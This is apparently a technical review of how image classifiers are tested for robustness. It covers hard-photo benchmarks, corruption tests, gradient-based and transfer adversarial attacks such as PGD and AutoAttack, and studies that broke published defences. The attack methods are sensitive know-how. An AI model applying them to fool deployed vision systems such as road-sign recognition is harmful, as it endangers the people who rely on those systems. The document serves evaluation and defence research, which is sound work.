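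ImageNet-A is less lopsided than that. Nearly every other classifier available at the time also failed on the pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, so most of them must be hard for classifiers in general. Small differences between classifiers are harder to interpret. DeiT-small, a transformer, scored 19.0%, and Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet of similar size, scored 14.6%. DeiT-small may be better at recognising objects, or it may only share fewer of ResNet-50's mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that DeiT benefited from a training technique that blends pictures together.

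Filtering also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 2% of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures showed something else. A good classifier would appear to fail on nearly all of these 1,628 pictures, so they could make up 18% of the 8,925 that survived the filter. The final selection by hand is therefore essential. The students memorised the list of classes so that they could also reject pictures that fitted more than one.

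### Changing one thing by a set amount

Photographs collected from the web differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a classifier failed on one of them. With computer graphics, a tester can change a single property and keep everything else the same.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, made test images difficult by varying the pose of the objects. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, which included a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, got 83.23% of images right when the objects were shown in ordinary views. This was slightly better than its score on real photographs, so the artificial look wasn't much of an obstacle. They then placed each object at random positions and rotations against a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in 3.09% of poses.

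That number is easy to misread because the random poses include fire trucks seen from underneath or from far away, and hardly any resemble what a car's camera would record. Alcorn and colleagues call labelling an object from an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task". But they also found real photographs of vehicles in similar positions, such as a school bus on its side, and a self-driving car would need to recognise such a vehicle.

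Their test of small changes is more informative. For each object, they took 100 poses that the classifier got right and changed one setting at a time. In a typical case, tipping the object by 8 degrees or moving it two pixels sideways was enough to cause an error. Since they tried only 100 random values for each setting, even smaller changes might have caused errors.

They also report that 99.9% of a sample of poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence fooled AlexNet too, and treat this as evidence that classifiers share the weakness. But AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses of the same objects wrong, so almost any set of poses would have fooled it and the figure adds very little. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different pictures, misclassified 75.5% of the poses. That result is harder to dismiss, because the study gives no comparable baseline for YOLOv3.

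Two later papers, both from 2022, extended the approach. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* used 180 images of each object at random rotations, and also rotated the background while the object stayed still. *Objaverse*, which introduced a large library of three-dimensional objects, includes a test with 12 random views of each object. The classifiers tested were versions of CLIP, which learned from captions instead of ImageNet's fixed labels, but the paper still found them "strongly overfit to standard views of objects".

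*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies predefined changes to real photographs to test classifiers on everyday image damage rather than the worst-case changes an attacker would compute. According to *RobustART* (2021), it has 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity. Applying all 75 combinations to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images produces 3.75 million test images.

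Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the work, deals with this by comparing each classifier with AlexNet, the network from 2012. If $E_s$ is the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

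and averaging it over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each classifier's error on clean pictures.

A classifier can improve on corruption error without improving on relative corruption error. Suppose AlexNet is wrong on 44% of clean pictures and 80% of blurred ones, while a newer classifier is wrong on 24% and 60%. The newer classifier's corruption error is 75% because it makes fewer mistakes on blurred pictures. Its relative corruption error is 100% because blur adds 36 points to both classifiers' error rates, so it is no better at coping with blur itself. In practice, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

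### When the changes combine

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, but images from a camera on a wet evening may be dark, blurred and degraded by a bad video signal all at once. The number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all. With three kinds of change and six levels of each, counting zero as a level, there are $6^3 = 216$ combinations, and with four kinds there are 1,296. All 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C would give about 470 billion, and each combination would have to be tested on thousands of pictures.

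In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) try to predict most of these results instead of measuring them. Of the 216 combinations of three changes, one leaves the picture unaltered, 15 involve a single change, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three. Their program tests the 91 combinations with at most two changes and estimates the results for the other 125.

The simplest way to estimate a classifier's accuracy under several changes at once is to multiply its accuracies under each one. If it gets 90% right under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third, and the changes act independently, it should get $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 50.4\%$ right under all three. This rule counts the classifier's ordinary errors more than once, a flaw the paper doesn't discuss. For example, if a classifier has 82% clean accuracy and two changes have no effect on it, the rule predicts 67%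 accuracy under both, when the true figure is still 82%.

TestifAI doesn't depend on this rule, because it trains a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, on the results of the tests it has run. Each training example pairs a combination of severity levels with whether the classifier got one picture right, so the forest can learn, for instance, that blur does more harm in the dark. To save more time, the program runs each test in batches of 100 pictures and stops once the accuracy settles.

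Arif and colleagues tried TestifAI on four vision tasks and one language task, and ran all 216 combinations for each to check the predictions. One task used 12,630 photographs of German traffic signs and a classifier that gets 97.6% of them right when they are unaltered. TestifAI needed 83% fewer runs of the classifier than full testing on this task, and 58% to 73% fewer on the others.

The predictions had an aggregate error of less than 7%, and more than 90% of them were within ten points of the true accuracy. But that share includes the 91 combinations the program had already measured. If all the large errors were among the other 125, as many as one in six of those predictions could have been off by more than ten points. On the 27 combinations that would worry a safety engineer most, where all three changes were at level three or higher, the average error was as high as 10.9 points on one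 of the tasks.

It is unclear whether TestifAI tends to be too optimistic. Arif and colleagues define the error as the predicted accuracy minus the true accuracy, but then describe a positive error as pessimistic, when by that definition it is optimistic. They acknowledge that TestifAI can be wrong when three changes interact in a way that testing them in pairs doesn't reveal, and recommend running a few three-way tests if a developer suspects this.

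Heavy combinations may also make a picture unrecognisable even to a person. Arif and colleagues use an automatic measure of image quality to screen out such pictures, but they found that some pictures with the same score were recognisable and others weren't, so somebody still has to look at the images and decide where the test stops being fair.

### Leaks and gaps

Once a test set is public, its pictures can end up in training data, and a classifier trained on them may score well without being any better. To guard against this, Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet under a licence that forbids anyone to tune a model on it, and gave every picture a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove just before use. The border makes copies easier to trace in other datasets, but only if whoever copies the pictures leaves it on.

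The ObjectNet team forbids training on its photographs but made one exception, retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 photographs of each class that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 29% to 50%, which the team considers a small gain compared with those from the same retraining on other datasets. Still, the result suggests that leaking test photographs into training could raise a model's accuracy by about 20 points, easily enough to change a ranking.

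ImageNet-A's photographs are more likely to appear in a model's training data, because they were on the open web, often with the correct label attached, before the set existed. General vision-language models learn from enormous collections of web pictures and captions, so a high score on ImageNet-A is hard to interpret unless the model's developer has searched the training data for the test images.

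A fixed set also covers only what its makers thought of or could collect. Barbu and colleagues started from a list of 420 household objects and removed those that workers couldn't move, such as beds, or couldn't safely handle, such as fire alarms, along with rare objects such as golf clubs. Everything left is an indoor object that a person can pick up and turn over. TestifAI has the same limitation, since its users choose the changes. Arif and colleagues recommend it for exploring a known family of changes rather than for discovering new ones.

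Barbu and colleagues propose regularly replacing ObjectNet with newly collected photographs, which their largely automated system makes practical. This would deal with most leaks, but photographs taken under the same instructions still wouldn't include stop signs.

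## Attack experiments: computing image changes that cause errors

ObjectNet's makers needed thousands of workers to collect difficult photographs. An attack starts with a photograph that the classifier already labels correctly and computes a harmful change to it. The algorithm can't simply aim for a wrong label, because until the label flips, the label gives no hint about which changes are helping. Attackers therefore use the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores get worse for the correct label. It is normally the same function that developers minimise in training. If $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the change, the attacker's problem is

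$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The altered image must also keep every brightness value within its normal range. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax value for the correct label. In the earlier road-sign example, the scores of 5, 3 and 1 give a loss of 0.143. The change that flipped the predicted label raises the loss to 0.823.

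### A single step

Nobody can try all the permitted changes, so Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as a straight line close to the original image. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slope $g_i$ of the loss for every brightness value at once. For small changes,

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x,\, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term in the sum involves only one brightness value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. A value with a positive slope goes up by the full $\varepsilon$, and a value with a negative slope goes down by the same amount:

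$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)$$

The fast gradient sign method changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph without moving any brightness value by more than about one level out of 255.

With a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, the method raised a simple linear classifier's error rate on handwritten digits to 99.9%. A neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the range is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend the budget because each pixel of a digit is basically ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit. That defence wouldn't work for a photograph of a road sign, where shades of grey matter.

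### Why chance doesn't find these images

Suppose a simple classifier decides between "stop sign" and "speed limit" by multiplying each brightness value by a weight and adding up the results. A high total means "stop sign". Each picture has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, giving 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and an attack may change each value by at most 4/255.

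An attacker who knows the weights lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Each change moves the total by less than two hundred-thousandths, but they all push it the same way:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 2.36$$

If the stop sign was ahead by 2, as in the softmax example, the label flips. Now suppose that someone tosses a coin for each value to decide whether to raise or lower it by 4/255. Most of the effects cancel out, and the total typically moves by only one standard deviation:

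$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 0.006$$

The coin tosses would close a gap of 2 only if their result fell nearly 330 standard deviations from the average, so no feasible number of repeats would help. Brightening the whole picture by 4/255 also fails to close the gap if the positive and negative weights roughly balance. A person who tests the classifier by hand with changes this small will therefore conclude that it is stable.

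The directed change has $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of a typical random one, where $n$ is the number of brightness values. The ratio is 388 here and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. It doesn't depend on how large the weights are, as long as they are all the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for this arithmetic to apply, because designers choose components that are easy to train. They trained a network on digits with $\varepsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. It still got 86.2% of the gradient-sign examples wrong, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. This result fits the arithmetic, since random noise almost never resembles the pattern an attacker would compute. It seems weaker evidence for their larger claim that linearity is the main cause of the problem.

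### Step, project, repeat

A slope measured at the original image may be a poor guide to what happens at the edge of the budget, because the loss curves along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss.) It begins at the original image or at a random point within the budget and repeats

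$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step of 3, a red value of 120 might go to 123, then 126, then 129, and the projection would return it to 128. If the slope later changes sign, the value starts to fall again.

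Repeating the step in smaller increments makes the attack much more effective. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures with a budget of 16/255. The single step fooled it on 49.2% of them, while ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

An attack must project the image change back within its limits during the search, not afterward. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a cap on the change to any single value to attacks that already limited the total change. Applying the cap during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attack's success than trimming the finished image. Trimming discards part of the change, whereas a search that applies the cap as it runs can use that part on other values.

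### Looking for the smallest change

PGD needs a budget before it starts. Minimum-norm attacks instead look for the smallest change that causes any error:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) \ne y$$

For the linear classifier above, dividing the gap of 2 by 150.528, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, gives the smallest sufficient change, about 3.4/255 at every value. A real network has no such formula, so the attack follows slopes as PGD does, but lowers its limit on the size of the change whenever it succeeds and raises it when it fails.

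The attack returns a distance for each picture, and these distances give the robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose five pictures have distances of 0, 3, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255, where 0 means the classifier was already wrong. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. Plotting it for all budgets gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls to zero. But the attack may have missed a smaller change for some pictures, in which case the true curve lies lower.

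### How AutoAttack removes the tester's choices

The tester chooses PGD's step size and loss, and a bad choice makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations. Most of the iterations in a thousand-iteration attack may therefore add almost nothing to the test.

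Auto-PGD replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that it adjusts as it runs. It starts at $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 iterations, the checks come after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and then more often. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, Auto-PGD halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It does the same if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not increased since.

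Cross-entropy can also make PGD fail when a classifier's scores are very far apart. Suppose a developer multiplies all the scores by 100, so that 5, 3 and 1 become 500, 300 and 100. Every possible picture keeps its label, and the classifier is as robust as before. But the softmax value of the top label is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the slopes to 0, leaving PGD with nothing to follow. Croce and Hein observed this on a published CIFAR-10 classifier, where nearly all of the slopes were zero. Dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work much better.

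They propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is −0.5 both for scores of 5, 3 and 1 and for scores of 500, 300 and 100. It becomes positive only when the classifier's predicted label is wrong. Average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the new loss. Both averages were over the same 43 classifiers, so more than five points of apparent robustness came from the choice of loss.

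AutoAttack runs four attacks on each classifier and counts a picture as a failure if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at a particular wrong label, once for each of nine labels.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine labels in turn.
- Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs and may try up to 5,000 altered versions of each picture.

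Combining different attacks matters more than the strength of any one of them. Square Attack doesn't use slopes, so it can still work on a classifier whose slopes are useless. Nine target labels cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of those on ImageNet, so the attack may miss an easier target there.

AutoAttack needs no tuning, so the developer of a defence can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. This was probably the main reason for its success. Croce and Hein ran it on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

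### A leaderboard and its fixed budgets

RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist attack, uses AutoAttack for all its scores. It reports robust accuracy at fixed budgets, both under the cap on the change to each brightness value and under a limit on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). For CIFAR-10, the distance limit is 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

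Fixing the attack and the budget makes scores from different research groups comparable, but the ranking then depends on the chosen budget. Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classifiers at a range of budgets. Under the distance limit, 17 of the CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two under the cap.

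This is less serious than it sounds, at least for the cap, where only one observed pair of classifiers reversed order above the standard budget. Most of the other reversals presumably happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy counts for more.

Changing the kind of limit has a much larger effect. One CIFAR-10 classifier, trained to resist changes under the cap, had a robust accuracy of 66.5% at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was only 9.1% when the researchers instead limited the sum of all the changes to 12. That limit averages about one brightness level per value, an eighth of the total change the cap allows. But an attacker limited only by the total can change a few values heavily, which the classifier had not learned to resist.

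### What happens to ordinary classifiers

Shirian and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a total change of at most 4, which averages a third of a brightness level per value. Their version of Auto-PGD caused errors on 96.04% of the pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Along with the 99.6% that Wang and colleagues measured on ResNet-50, this suggests that an attacker with full access can make a classifier without special training fail on almost any picture.

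Two CIFAR-10 classifiers in the study by Scionis and colleagues are nearly the same as ordinary classifiers in this respect, because their training covered only changes to a small number of values. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both to 0.0% at 8/255. It needed fewer than 200 passes per picture, about as many as its first attack uses, so almost no pictures were left for the other three.

The success rates for a vision transformer were lower. On ImageNet, with a total change of at most 20, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.50% of pictures and another attack, FMN, on 76.00%. Anyone who had run only Auto-PGD would have overestimated the network's robustness by at least 12 points. Auto-PGD's success rate rose to 67.25% when Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to each value at 4/255. Every change the cap permits was also available without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some changes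 that would have fooled the network.

### Attacks without access to the network

An attacker with black-box access can't compute slopes directly. If the classifier returns scores, the attacker can estimate a slope by altering one brightness value and measuring how the scores change. Doing this for every value of a 224 by 224 picture would take over 150,000 queries for a single step, so practical attacks must use far fewer. AutoAttack, for example, allows 5,000 queries for Square Attack. Wang and colleagues call attacks that use scores score-based. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the label, so most queries provide very little information.

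A transfer attack computes the adversarial example on a substitute network, without querying the target. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes on altered images. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred such methods and ran them under the same conditions, mostly with ResNet-50 as the substitute and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the error rates that five of them caused.

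| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

VGG-16 is an older network of the same general type as ResNet-50, and ViT and Swin are vision transformers. Taking ten steps instead of one makes the attack far stronger on the substitute but weaker on the other networks, apparently because the extra steps exploit peculiarities of ResNet-50. Momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, reduces this problem. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly, on the theory that such regions are less specific to one network. OPS computes slopes from many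 transformed and slightly disturbed copies of the image.

A substitute that resembles the target still helps the attacker, but much less with the newest methods. An attacker can also use several substitutes at once. With momentum alone, attacking four networks together raised the error rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%.

These rates are for a budget of 16/255, which is four times the usual one for ImageNet, and transfer may be much less successful at 4/255. The rates also count every wrong answer on an altered picture, including any that the target would have given without the alteration. That may be why a classifier with adversarial training had an error rate of about 40% under nearly all the weaker attacks.

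Causing a particular error is also much harder than causing any error at all. ViT misclassified 90.6% of the OPS images when any wrong label counted. When the attack had to produce a label chosen in advance, it succeeded 13.0% of the time, even with 300 steps instead of ten. L2T, which learns which transformations to apply to the picture, did best in this test, but succeeded only 41.5% of the time on ViT. Making a car read a particular speed limit is therefore harder than making it ignore a stop sign, which requires only some error.

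Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods transfer less well than older ones. They blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers leave out the most relevant competing methods or compare a method with weaker types of attack. A developer who tests a product with a recent transfer attack could therefore get a worse test than an attack from years earlier would provide.

### Changes of other kinds

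Limiting the size of brightness changes is mathematically convenient, but attackers have other options. A sparse attack alters only a few values, each by any amount, and the extreme case is a one-pixel attack.

Attacks with a limit on the total change also tend to concentrate it on a few values, but Shirian and colleagues found that the attacks rarely need to. They capped the change to any single value at 32/255 in 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset. The attacks kept a median of 97% of their success and spread the change over nearly three times as many values. A defence that only looks for a few very bright or very dark pixels would therefore be easy to get around.

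A patch attack changes only a small region of the picture, but can change it completely. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, classify printed patches, patterned glasses frames and painted textures as physically realisable attacks. The pattern has to work from various distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker must compute it for many views at once.

An attack can also change an object's position instead of its colours. The computer-graphics study that tipped a school bus by a few degrees was, in effect, a random search for position changes that cause errors. Moving an object can change pixel brightness by far more than 8/255, so robust accuracy at that limit doesn't measure how well a classifier resists this kind of attack.

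### Testing the attacks

A weak attack makes a classifier look strong, so testers need to know how good their attacks are. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues describe AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Each attack gets the same number of passes through the network, and AttackBench keeps the best image the attack finds during the run, even if later steps produce worse ones.

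For every picture, AttackBench takes the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. These distances give the lowest known curve of robust accuracy against budget. It then scores each attack by how close its own curve comes to that one:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{A_0 - A}{A_0 - A^*}$$

$A$ is the area under the attack's curve, $A^*$ is the area under the lowest known curve, and $A_0$ is the area if no attack ever succeeded. If $A_0$ is 10 and $A^*$ is 4, an attack with an area of 4.6 has an optimality of 90%.

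Auto-PGD was among the four best attacks, but only in some versions. On CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in the AdvLib software library and 26% in another, ART. In the example above, a score of 26% would leave an area of 8.4 out of 10, so the classifier would look almost unaffected. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found versions that crash or mix up the label numbering. A report that a classifier "withstood Auto-PGD" therefore means little unless it names the software and the settings.

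No single attack is best on every picture, so Scionis and colleagues combine several minimum-norm attacks. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack would improve optimality most per extra pass. The program chose a combination using 17 classifiers, and they tested it on 13 others. The results below compare this combination, at 12,000 passes per picture, with AutoAttack at the standard budgets.

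| Limit on the change | Classifiers on which the combination was at least as strong | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| Sum of all changes | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Cap on each value | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The largest difference was on an ImageNet classifier that scored 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. Under the cap, which researchers have studied most, AutoAttack is still slightly better. Each test used 1,000 pictures, so a difference of 0.2 points is two pictures.

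AutoAttack usually used far fewer passes than the combination, which gave the combination a slight advantage. On the ImageNet classifier with the largest gap, AutoAttack used about 2,200 per picture. But the combination had already reduced that classifier's accuracy to 16.8% with 4,000 passes, so most of the improvement came from choosing different attacks.

### Which way the errors go

Since a better attack may always find more failures, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure for the same pictures and threat model:

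$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy after all attacks} \;\le\; \text{accuracy after any one attack}$$

Adding an attack or more passes can lower the limit but never raise it, and Scionis and colleagues use this to reduce computing time. A developer who has tested one classifier with 12,000 passes can test a new candidate with 4,000. If the candidate's curve already lies below the older classifier's, the developer can reject the candidate, because further passes can't raise its curve. The comparison is valid for their combination of attacks, but it doesn't prove that the older classifier is more robust, because its curve is also only an upper limit, which a different attack might lower further.

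All the attacks in Scionis and colleagues' combination follow slopes, so a defence that makes the slopes useless could appear robust when it isn't, and extra passes wouldn't reveal the problem. They acknowledge this and suggest adding attacks that don't use slopes, as AutoAttack already does with Square Attack.

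## Re-examinations of defences that had passed their tests

Researchers who publish a defence against adversarial examples usually report which attacks it withstood. They ran most of those attacks themselves, so other researchers have good reason to check the results. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

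Most re-examinations came from a few large studies, which covered ten defences in 2017, nine in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022. The 2022 study, by Croce and other researchers, looked at defences that adapt while the classifier is in use. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published attacks tend to break many at once.

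### Attacking the defence as well as the classifier

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. A detector flags altered pictures so that the system can reject them, rather than trying to label them correctly. All ten failed when the attacker took them into account, and many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker had ignored them.

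Taking a detector into account means changing the loss. The usual loss doesn't depend on the alarm, so Carlini and Wagner chose a suitable loss for each detector. A simple one would be

$$L_{\text{total}}(x+\delta) = L(x+\delta,\, y) - c\,D(x+\delta)$$

where $D$ is the detector's alarm score and $c$ sets how much it counts. An attack that climbs this loss moves towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through.

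An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that a test shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing time, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.

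### How a defence can hide the slopes

Most attacks follow the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each brightness value. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples, so the attack fails even though such examples exist within the budget. A simple case is the classifier AutoAttack's designers came across, in which the computer rounded the slopes to zero.

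Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate and had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven masked the gradient as a direct result of their design. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

The thermometer encoding defence replaces each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) allows the value to reach 0.711, which becomes 1111111000. The attacker could use that change but can't find it from the slope. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the real encoding to get the classifier's output, but computed the slopes as if each digit rose gradually from 0 to 1. The resulting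 slopes are approximate but accurate enough to guide an attack.

The same method works on PixelDefend, which uses a generative network to clean a picture before the classifier receives it. The cleaning takes so many steps that slopes computed back through it shrink to almost nothing. Since the cleaned picture closely resembles the original, the attacker can compute the slopes as if the cleaning did nothing.

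Other defences change the picture or the network at random each time they run, which makes the slopes noisy. Suppose that the true slope for one brightness value is 1, and that the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. A single measurement then has the wrong sign 37% of the time. Averaging ten measurements lowers this to about 15%, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.04%. The attack therefore averages the slopes over many random draws $t$:

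$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

The table compares the robust accuracy that some of the designers had measured with what Athalye and colleagues found.

| Defence | Images | Designers' figure | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
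| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Image transformations such as quilting | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

On ImageNet, the attacks succeeded every time, even though they had to produce a wrong label chosen in advance. Averaging over the random choices broke the random resizing defence, whose designers had considered an attack that covered more of those choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

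The second row shows that combining defences can make a classifier less robust. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so adding thermometer encoding lowered robustness while raising the reported score. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the combined classifier had trained against a weak attack and so couldn't resist a stronger one. Of the nine defences, only adversarial training and a close variant performed as claimed.

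### Signs of a faulty test

A tester can often notice gradient masking without designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list several results that shouldn't occur if an attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one. The iterated attack can adjust its direction as it goes, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must be missing something.
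- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. With no limit, an attacker could replace the stop sign with a photograph of a speed limit sign, so any remaining accuracy comes from a failure of the attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. A search that follows useful slopes should have found them far more easily.
- A much larger budget doesn't cause more errors. Every change allowed under the small budget is also allowed under the large one, and a larger budget should add many more harmful changes.

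Some of these signs were already in the published results. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack, but 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. Comparing the two numbers could have shown that the white-box attack was too weak.

Testers can also check an attack by planting adversarial examples for it to find. They retrain the classifier's last layer so that every test picture has a wrongly classified picture close by, then run the attack. Any miss is therefore a failure of the attack. Researchers planted trojans to test bug-finding tools in a similar way.

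A defence that shows no warning signs may still be weak. Athalye and colleagues say that their list of signs may not cover every case, and a tester who runs only one-step attacks can't compare them with iterative attacks, which is the first check. The designers of one of the seven broken defences, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had tested it only with a one-step attack.

### When the designers had already tried

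By 2020, many designers of defences had started to run their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried this, and got past all of them. The designers' attacks were typically incomplete. No single strategy would have defeated every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each needs tuning to a particular defence.

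A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack is a poor final test, because nobody checks whether a particular defence calls for a different attack.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* presented a defence that did not use adversarial training. The paper reported a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, at 8/255. Both scores were close to or above the best on the public leaderboard at the time.

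The defence makes copies of each picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour, and gives the classifier all the copies at once. It then takes predictions from many of the network's layers instead of only the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack changes the final answer from "dog" to "car", predictions from the middle layers are still mostly "dog".

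A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, then shifts each label's scores so that the highest across the layers is zero. In the released version, the final score for a label is the third-highest of its shifted scores. An attacker therefore can't make the classifier answer "car" just by pushing one layer's score for "car" extremely high.

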